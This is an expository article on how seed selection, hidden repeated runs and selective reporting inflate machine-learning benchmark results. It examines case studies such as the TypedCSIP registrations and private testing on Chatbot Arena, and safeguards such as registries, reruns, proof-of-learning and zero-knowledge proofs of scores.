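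The ban on extra runs matters because every look at the data is another chance to declare success. If scores are normally distributed with known variance, a developer who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches has a 14% chance of a false positive, and ten batches raise it to 19%. A developer who wants the option to stop early can register a stricter threshold for each look. For five looks, testing at about the 1.6% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

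### Crashed runs and backup seeds

If a run fails because of a lost network connection, the developer can repeat it with the same seed, since the failure is not evidence about the training method. This doesn't apply to a run whose loss explodes, because other users of the method may have the same problem.

The plan in *TypedCSIP* separated the two cases automatically. A program searched the error messages for memory errors, GPU errors and lost connections. If it had found one, it would have retried the run up to twice with the same seed. After a training failure, it would have moved to the next of twelve backup seeds. The operator could see whether the program was running, but a filter hid the scores. All the main runs finished, so the researchers never needed a backup seed.

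Backup seeds keep the number of runs constant, but they can hide a serious fault in a method. Suppose the baseline always scores 84, while a new method scores 85 on nine seeds out of ten and collapses to 20 on the tenth. The new method averages 78.5, which is 5.5 points below the baseline. If a backup seed replaces each collapse, the study reports a gain of one point instead. It is safer to give failed runs a score fixed in advance, such as that of random guessing, or at least to report the number of failures next to the mean.

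### The TypedCSIP registrations

In *TypedCSIP*, Yao Liu and Tien Ping Tan trained models to decide whether a provision in Chinese legislation conflicts with a higher-ranking law and, if so, in which of four ways. The new method first trains the model on the contrast between each conflicting provision and a version corrected by legal experts. The baseline skips this stage. The score is macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each class and gives equal weight to all five classes (no conflict and the four types of conflict).

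Their decision rule required a mean gain over the baseline of at least 0.8 points. It also required the lower ends of two 95% intervals, the t-interval and a bootstrap interval, to be above zero. The bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the averages found by repeatedly redrawing the seed differences at random with replacement.

The first test, registered on 14 May 2026, used nine seeds. The mean gain was 1.088 points, with a bootstrap interval from 0.122 to 2.051. The t-interval ran from −0.098 to 2.274, so the test narrowly failed because this interval included zero. This kind of bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few seeds, so the t-interval in effect decides the outcome.

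A day later, the researchers registered a second test with eighteen new seeds. They also changed the method so that the model keeps training on the first stage's task during fine-tuning. They promised not to add more seeds, and to stop presenting the method as a main contribution if it failed.

The eighteen differences, two of them negative, ranged from −0.44 to 3.18 points, with a mean of 0.916 and a standard deviation of 0.941. The standard error is 0.941/√18 = 0.222, and multiplying by 2.11 gives 0.468, so the interval runs from 0.448 to 1.384, and the test passed. Repeating the comparison with SAILER, a language model pretrained on Chinese legal text, gave a gain of 1.288 points, with an interval from 0.602 to 1.974.

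Passing does not show that the true gain is at least 0.8 points, because the interval extends well below 0.8. If the true gain on this test set is exactly 0.916 points, another eighteen seeds would reach the 0.8 threshold only about 70% of the time.

The researchers then reran the original method on the same eighteen seeds. It gained 1.137 points, with an interval from 0.691 to 1.583, and would also have passed. In the published scores for each seed, the redesigned method was 0.22 points behind the original, with an interval from −0.84 to +0.40, so there is no sign that the redesign helped.

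Liu and Tan attribute the first failure to the small sample, but the results from those nine seeds were also unusually scattered. The first interval implies that the nine differences had a standard deviation of 1.54, compared with 0.90 when the same method ran on eighteen seeds. With the smaller spread, nine seeds would have been enough.

The second test followed the rule against adding runs, since the researchers used new seeds and did not pool the results, but it gave them another chance to pass. A method with no effect has a 2.5% chance of producing a t-interval entirely above zero in one attempt and a 4.9% chance of doing so at least once in two. Requiring a minimum gain of 0.8 points lowers both figures. Readers can account for the extra attempt because the researchers disclosed the first failure.

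### Luck in the seeds and luck in the test items

The interval from 0.448 to 1.384 estimates how the result would vary if someone retrained the models with new seeds and tested them on the same 696 records. It doesn't account for the chance that different records would have favoured the baseline. When the researchers kept the eighteen seeds and resampled the test records, the interval widened to −0.413 to 2.250. Under the plan, this was a secondary analysis that could not change the verdict. The study therefore supports the claim that the method beats the baseline on this test set, but gives weaker evidence about other legislation.

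Running more seeds would barely reduce the uncertainty. The test-item interval implies a standard error of about 0.68 points from the choice of test records, three times the 0.22 from the seeds. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.71 points with eighteen seeds and would still be 0.68 with a thousand. Assuming the same average gain, the test set would need roughly 1,500 records to bring the lower end of the test-item interval above zero.

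Seeds can matter more when there are few runs. For a single pair of models in this study, the seed would have contributed 0.94 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose Greek-language models varied widely between seeds, found that the variance from training was about twice the test-item variance that researchers usually report.

For claims of equivalence, Singh gives a formula for the number of test items. If two models differ in whether they answer correctly on a share p of the items, and the declared margin is m, the test needs about

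6.18 × p/m² items

for an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal models are equivalent. In one comparison, two ways of compressing the same model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The small gap concealed disagreement on 17.66% of the items, so a margin of two points would have required 2,730 items. Both methods use a small random sample of text to set the compression. Changing only that sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons, so this study needed both more items and more seeds.

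The formula assumes that the items are independent. In the legislation study, 452 of the 696 test records had the same law and the same expert correction as a training record, although only five input pairs appeared in both sets. This overlap suggests that many test records are also related to each other, in which case resampling them one at a time would make even the wide interval too narrow. To check whether the method was merely recalling corrections from training, the researchers compared the 452 records with the other 244. The gain was −0.31 points on the 452 and 3.14 on the 244, the opposite of what recall would produce. They added this check after seeing the main result, and the two groups contain different mixes of classes.

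Xiao had a similar problem, because the 400 test programs gave the model only 298 distinct inputs. Xiao based the conclusions on those 298 inputs, and one of the six significant results was no longer significant.

### Whether the hash rules out seed selection

The eighteen main seeds came from the first registration's SHA-256 hash, which begins with 8607bca5 (2,248,653,989 in decimal). This number initialized a pseudorandom generator, which drew the main seeds and twelve backups from a pool that excluded seeds used earlier. Liu and Tan write that the procedure "rules out post-hoc seed selection as a source of inflation".

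That is true of selection after the second plan was registered, but the hash already existed when they wrote the code that turned it into seeds. The record does not rule out that, before registering the plan, someone tried the last eight digits, a larger pool or a different generator, and trained models with each resulting list. Picking the best of ten lists would be expected to raise the mean gain by 0.34 points, and the actual result exceeded the 0.8 threshold by only 0.12.

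Nothing suggests that the seed list was chosen for favorable results, and two facts count against it. First, training both methods on one list took 11.8 hours on the researchers' GPU, and the two registrations were only a day apart. Second, the gains on the two language models have a correlation of −0.16 across the eighteen seeds, so a list chosen for good luck on the first model would have given no advantage on the second, SAILER, where the gain was larger. Taking the seeds from a later beacon output would have made these arguments unnecessary.

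### MLPerf

Some competitions reduce the effect of luck by requiring repeated runs, without publishing a list of seeds in advance. MLPerf compares computer systems by how quickly they train a model to a target quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* reports that the organisers chose five runs for image tasks because that was enough to place 90% of entries from the same system within 5% of each other. Other tasks needed ten runs to place 90% within 10%. The organisers discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest.

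The current procedure is similar. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the number of runs depends on the benchmark, and the averages are still uncertain by very roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists the minimum numbers of runs for an older round, from three for a large language model to 40 for medical image segmentation.

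Averaging reduces the benefit of picking a lucky set of runs. The trimmed average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so a submitter who secretly completes five sets of ten and submits the fastest gains about 0.4 single-run standard deviations. Picking the fastest of five single runs would gain 1.16 with a tenth of the computation.

A second rule removes much of the remaining benefit of a lucky seed. If a system reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version needs with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up to what the expected number of passes would take. If the reference needs three passes and each takes ten minutes, a lucky run that finishes after 2.7 passes takes 27 minutes but counts as 30. This correction works wherever the seed came from. The contest can use it because it measures the speed of a system, which can be separated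 from luck in learning. Most studies of training methods measure the learning itself, so they can't correct for luck this way.

Submitters must also publish their code and the log of every run in the submission, and entries go through peer review before publication. The closed division requires a model equivalent to the reference, and Kanter lists the random order of the data among the things submitters cannot change in that division.

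A fixed rule for discarding runs is important. MLCommons' *Science Benchmark Policy Draft (Training)* (2021) includes an optional measure in which a submitter trains many models and records the time until the last one finishes. The submitter can remove slow models as long as a minimum number remains, and reports the number kept rather than the number trained. With ten models, the last would finish about 1.54 standard deviations later than average. A submitter who trained fifteen and removed the slowest five could report a time only 0.34 standard deviations above average.

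### AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun

AlgoPerf compares training algorithms on a set of workloads, each with its own dataset, model and target score. To discourage entrants from tuning their algorithms to the public workloads, the organisers also draw held-out variants after the entries are final. This resembles drawing test items after a developer has frozen a model, except that here the algorithm is frozen. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, reports that the held-out workloads were a real constraint, but their targets were not strict enough to have a large effect.

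The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) discusses using it to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress. The original version took 45 minutes, and *Modded-NanoGPT* lists a later record of 2 minutes 20 seconds.

*modded nanogpt* requires a record to have enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that its mean loss is no higher than 3.28. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0014 across runs, a one-sided t-test requires a mean of at most about 3.2744 with three runs, 3.2785 with eight and 3.2792 with twenty. Contestants therefore have a reason to report more runs, because doing so lets them stop training slightly earlier.

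The rule has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't fix the number of runs, so a contestant can keep adding runs until the test succeeds. Second, it doesn't account for contestants trying many ideas. If fifty changes each leave the mean loss at exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports that, in the search for one record, a single run eliminated about a third of the ideas and most of the others went on to eight runs. The screening run should not count among the eight, because an idea may have survived that run by luck.

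Requiring a minimum improvement makes lucky seeds less useful. Parameter Golf, a related contest from OpenAI, requires a record to improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error) and to be statistically significant at the 0.01 level, according to its guide to *record submissions*. One entry, *Aggressive SGD TTT* (2026), reports results for seeds 1337, 42 and 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 bits per byte. With that much variation, choosing the best three of ten seeds would lower the average by about 0.0009 bits per byte, less than the required improvement. Prime Intellect says the statistical threshold in the speedrun's optimiser track is there "to prevent seed hacking".

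### When to report every run instead

If a developer reports every run, it doesn't matter how the seeds were chosen, because there is nothing left to select. Reporting every run works better than committing to a list of seeds when runs take little enough compute to do in large numbers, or when the hardware gives different results for the same seed. It also works better for exploratory work, where nobody can say at the start how many versions of a method they will try.

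A committed list of seeds is more useful when a study has only a few runs. Replacing the worst of three runs with a fresh one raises the average by an expected 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the worst of forty. Readers can also use the list to check for missing results. If a plan names seeds for eighteen runs and the paper reports seventeen, anyone can see that one is missing. With only a promise to report "all runs", readers have no number to check against.

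## Detecting runs that were made but not reported

A published list of seeds helps readers notice a missing run only if that run is on the list. A developer can register several plans and publish only one, or make runs that no plan mentions. The commitment still shows that the reported runs followed the published plan, but not what else the developer registered or ran.

### Ten plans for a method that does nothing

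Suppose a developer has a training method with no effect and writes ten plans to compare it with a baseline. Each plan specifies the code, the number of runs, a test at the 5% level and a future beacon output. The plans differ only in their titles, but that is enough to give each one different seeds. The developer registers all ten, carries them out and publishes one that passes.

If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fourteen plans the chance exceeds one half, and with 59 it reaches 95%. The published plan will look valid because its timestamp is earlier than the beacon output, its seeds match the derivation, and anyone who repeats the runs on the same setup can get the same scores. Liu and Tan's comparison of two methods on eighteen seeds took 11.8 hours on one GPU, so running ten studies of that size is feasible and would take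 about five days.

The table shows how hidden plans weaken a published result. It assumes that a method that works passes each test 80% of the time. The last column is the chance that the developer has a passing plan to publish if the method works, divided by the chance of having one if it doesn't.

| Plans registered | Chance that a useless method passes at least once | Strength of the evidence |
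|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |

A reader who knew about all ten plans could require significance at the 0.5% level, which would lower the overall chance of a false positive to 4.9%. But only the developer knows how many plans there were.

Some unreported runs are harmless. A developer can try fifty versions of a method in private, pick the best and register one plan with new seeds and new test items. If the method has no effect, the chance of a false positive is still 5%, because luck in the private runs doesn't carry over. The harm comes from runs that the developer would have reported if they had gone well.

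### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of this kind of selection at AI companies comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one language model beats another depend on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

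Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were privately testing, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten private variants, the start-up Reka had one and academic labs had none. A company could see each variant's score and publish only the best. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

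The researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants, so the count shows that Meta could select among variants but not how much it gained from doing so. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation but reported it inconsistently. Their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. By the best-of-n formula, the standard deviation between variants would have to be 65 points for the first figure and 27 for the second, so they can't both come from the same assumptions.

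Their experiment on the live site is more informative. They submitted one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. A company that publishes only the higher score still gains from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

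### The operators' reply and the current rules

The site's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. They put the actual gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against equal opponents and without ties, a score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would gain 2.25 times that, or 14 points. This gain shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model.

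Arena also denied favouring large companies. It had published its testing policy in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

The calculation covers only luck in the votes. If the variants differ in quality, picking the best one brings a lasting gain. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable for a claim about a released model. But if one company made 27 attempts and another made one, the ranking can mislead someone who uses it to compare their training methods.

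Fresh votes also don't correct for a developer tailoring its model to the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contain neither measure. Developers may test multiple variants before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. But once a public model starts being tested, nobody can stop the test, and the site publishes the score.

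The main change since the dispute is a "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label marks the score of any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes have come in. This reduces the effect of luck in the votes, but the number of attempts remains private. Arena may also have a commercial reason not to disclose private results. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

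### Public lists of registrations

A registry can show that unpublished plans exist by publishing a list of everything each developer has registered. The entries can be hashes, so the contents of the plans stay secret. If a developer publishes one plan and the list shows ten, readers know there were nine others.

Karamuk and colleagues built a version of this into NoCherry, whose servers accept only one commitment per name. Each server publishes signed lists of the names a key has used and includes in each receipt the number of commitments it holds in the same series. A broader alternative is a transparency log, a public record in which every new entry depends on the earlier ones, so its operator can't delete an entry unnoticed.

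Such a list costs little to run, but each entry has to name a real person or organisation, because a developer could otherwise use a new key for each plan. Even with verified names, a company could register plans through a subsidiary or individual employees. Readers also have to know which plans belong together. Nine other hashes might be nine attempts at the same comparison or nine unrelated projects, so each public entry should at least name the method and the benchmark. Some companies will object that this reveals their work to competitors.

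Readers can't use a list of registrations to detect runs that were never registered. A developer could privately run a comparison with seeds from a beacon, but couldn't later present it as registered in advance. The list therefore works best where readers refuse to treat unregistered results as confirmation.

### A duty to report every plan

A list of registered plans shows that other plans exist, but not their results. A journal, leaderboard or regulator could require developers to report the result of every registered plan by a deadline, including plans they abandoned. Panossian disclosed three abandoned attempts voluntarily, but a developer with something to hide would have to be required to do so.

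If all ten plans in the earlier example became public, readers would see one success and nine failures. They could also average the results. The average of ten equally large studies has about a third of the standard error of a single study, so it would probably show that the method does nothing useful.

In medicine, US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post their results, usually within a year of completion. Many sponsors have still reported late or not at all, so someone must also check for overdue reports and penalize those responsible. In machine learning, a conference could reject new papers from authors with overdue reports, or a leaderboard's operators could remove their entries.

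The main drawback of a strict duty to report is the work of reporting failures, which a short standard form would reduce. It also gives developers a reason to register fewer studies. They could run a study privately, register it only after seeing that it works, and then repeat it with new seeds. This is harmless if the repetition really uses new seeds and new test items, but the failed studies still go unreported.

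### Independent reruns

An independent rerun with new seeds can restore the strength of the evidence, though it doesn't reveal how many plans the developer hid. If a method has no effect, a rerun at the 5% level succeeds 5% of the time, whether the developer registered one plan or a hundred. A success is again 16 times as likely for a method that works as for one that doesn't. Whoever does the rerun must report the result either way. If ten outside teams each reran the method and only successes were reported, there would be the same 40% chance of a false success.

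A rerun needs new seeds, because repeating the published ones only confirms that the developer didn't invent the scores. If the rerun also uses new test items, it checks whether the result depended on the original items.

Reruns have become easier to organise because AI agents can do much of the work. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face asked volunteers to use coding agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and classed 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that was false or contested.

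These figures don't measure selective reporting. A rerun can fail because files are missing or the agent tests a much smaller model, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. The budget was also small. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to apply could each receive $20 of computing credit. The credits totaled at most $15,000, or less than $7 per paper examined.

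A full rerun takes about as much computation as the original study. This is reasonable for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining a large model. The developer also has to share the code and data, or at least give the outside team access to them.

### Records of computing use

Cloud bills and computing cluster logs can put an upper limit on how many runs a developer could have made. Liu and Tan's 36 runs took 11.8 hours, or about 20 minutes each. If the GPU's owner certified that a developer had used it for only 15 hours, the developer could have made at most nine more runs. If the record showed 118 hours, the developer could have completed nine more studies of the same size.

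Such a record shows how much computation took place but not its purpose. The extra hours might have gone to debugging or another project, so they do not prove selective reporting. A developer who owns the hardware also controls the logs, and one who rents it can leave out bills from a second supplier. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the developer had no other hardware.

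These records work best for large pretraining runs. Training the 70-billion-weight model described earlier on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 18 days on 10,000 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. A second run would be hard to overlook in a complete record. But developers are also least likely to repeat these runs for a better score. Records are least useful for evaluation splits, because a laptop can try a thousand splits in seconds.

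### Proof-of-learning

Computing records don't show whether the reported run took place as described. Proof-of-learning is a way to check this without repeating the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original scheme, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next save, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

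Chips can round differently, so the original scheme accepts small differences between the trainer's weights and the verifier's. Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance to pass off false records. Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by prescribing the seed and choosing the stages to check at random:

1. The trainer hashes the latest block of a blockchain together with their own identity. The result is the seed for the run.
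2. The trainer trains the model in stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one.
3. The verifier picks some stages at random.
4. The trainer reveals the weights at the start and end of those stages. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the stages and compares the results.

The blockchain serves as a randomness beacon. Nobody knows the block in advance, so the trainer can't submit a model they trained earlier with another seed. The prescribed seed also ensures that the trainer and verifier use the same data order. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may still round differently, and suggest using high-precision arithmetic with a tolerance too small for any useful attack.

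The scheme is designed to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. Suppose a trainer fakes ten of 100 stages and the verifier checks five at random. The trainer saves a tenth of the computation but has a 42% chance of being caught and losing the reward, so cheating doesn't pay if the reward covers the cost of honest training.

A researcher who wants a better score has different incentives and may need to alter only one stage, which a check of five stages out of 100 would miss 95% of the time. The scheme also doesn't limit the number of honest attempts. The researcher gets a new seed with each new block or identity, and so can train with ten seeds, keep a valid proof of each run and report only the best.

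### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a design that records every training step and replays a few of them during the run. Before each step, the software hashes the data batch, the optimizer's state (values that training carries from one step to the next) and a compressed projection of the weights. After the step, it hashes the new weights and state. It uses a pseudorandom draw to decide whether to replay the step only after recording these hashes, so the trainer can't limit cheating to steps that will escape the check. Each signed record includes a hash of the previous one.

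The replay uses the same compiled program on the trainer's own hardware, so a deterministic step should give exactly the same result. This avoids the differences between machines that forced earlier schemes to allow a tolerance. Later, readers only need to check the record, which they can do on an ordinary processor.

In the main tests, the software replayed 1% of steps. At that rate, the chance that replay misses all of k false steps is 0.99^k, or 37% for 100 false steps and 0.7% for 500. The projection of the weights is also likely to reveal a change made between recorded steps. For a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

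The main weakness is that the recording software runs on the trainer's machine. The practical version hides the software's secrets in deliberately obscure code, and Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't extract or imitate those secrets. Their formal proofs instead assume a version that uses cryptography to prove the software ran correctly, and that version would be slower.

The design also has the verifier accept only one attempt for each single-use number and count an aborted run as a failure. This prevents a dishonest trainer from restarting under the same number until the random checks happen to miss the false steps. It doesn't stop a trainer from completing ten runs under ten numbers and publishing only one certificate.

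Liu and Sharma have built a public leaderboard that receives these records during training. Its operator could therefore publish every run that starts, including those the developer later abandons. Together with verified identities, this would provide the public list of attempts that the certificates lack. The leaderboard can also record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but it does not verify the scoring.

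### Proofs about training data

A developer could use the registered seeds and still gain an advantage by secretly training on test items. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a statistical check of training data that, as Liu and Sharma describe it, relies on a model temporarily fitting recently seen examples unusually well. A verifier can use the check to test whether the declared data appeared at the declared point in training.

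The method is fairly fast, but in Liu and Sharma's tests it could not reliably detect undeclared data. A model can show all the expected traces of its declared data even if the developer has added a few hundred test questions. Training Witnesses instead records hashes of all the token sequences in each batch, so a verifier can check whether the developer used a particular text. These hashes match only identical sequences, so the check would miss a reworded test question.

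### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove its model's test score while keeping the weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three uses: proving that a committed model produced a particular output, that every training step was correct, or that training had a particular property.

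Proving every training step is still very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a modest image classifier. At that rate, proving the 80,957 training steps of the OPEN-1B language model would take 2.3 years, and this is an underestimate because each step of such a large model would take much longer to prove.

The researchers therefore prove only the finished model's score. The auditor first chooses what to measure, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on them.

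For texts of 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations rather than a complete proof. The method uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. This removes discrepancies from floating-point rounding, but the certified score is for the rounded copy and may differ slightly from the released model's score.

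As with public draws, the developer has to commit to the model before anyone chooses the test data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable when developers could know the audit data in advance. The proofs were mathematically sound, but a certified result on known data did not guarantee similar performance on new data.

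### Why proof of one run can't reveal the others

Even a perfect proof that a run used the registered code, data and seeds and achieved the reported score would not show whether the developer had made other runs, because it would contain information about only that run. A developer who made ten runs, each with its own proof, could delete nine and report the tenth. The reader would receive the same file as if the developer had made only that run.

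Evidence about the other runs has to come from someone who saw them start, or from a limit on what the developer could have computed. The developer can make this limit more precise by proving how it used its hardware. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and can prove what it did with 690,000 of them. If one run of the method takes 3,000 GPU-hours, the remaining 30,000 are enough for at most ten hidden runs, provided that the developer used no other hardware. Even with 96% of the computation accounted for, the reported run could be the best of eleven, with an expected gain of 1.59 standard deviations.
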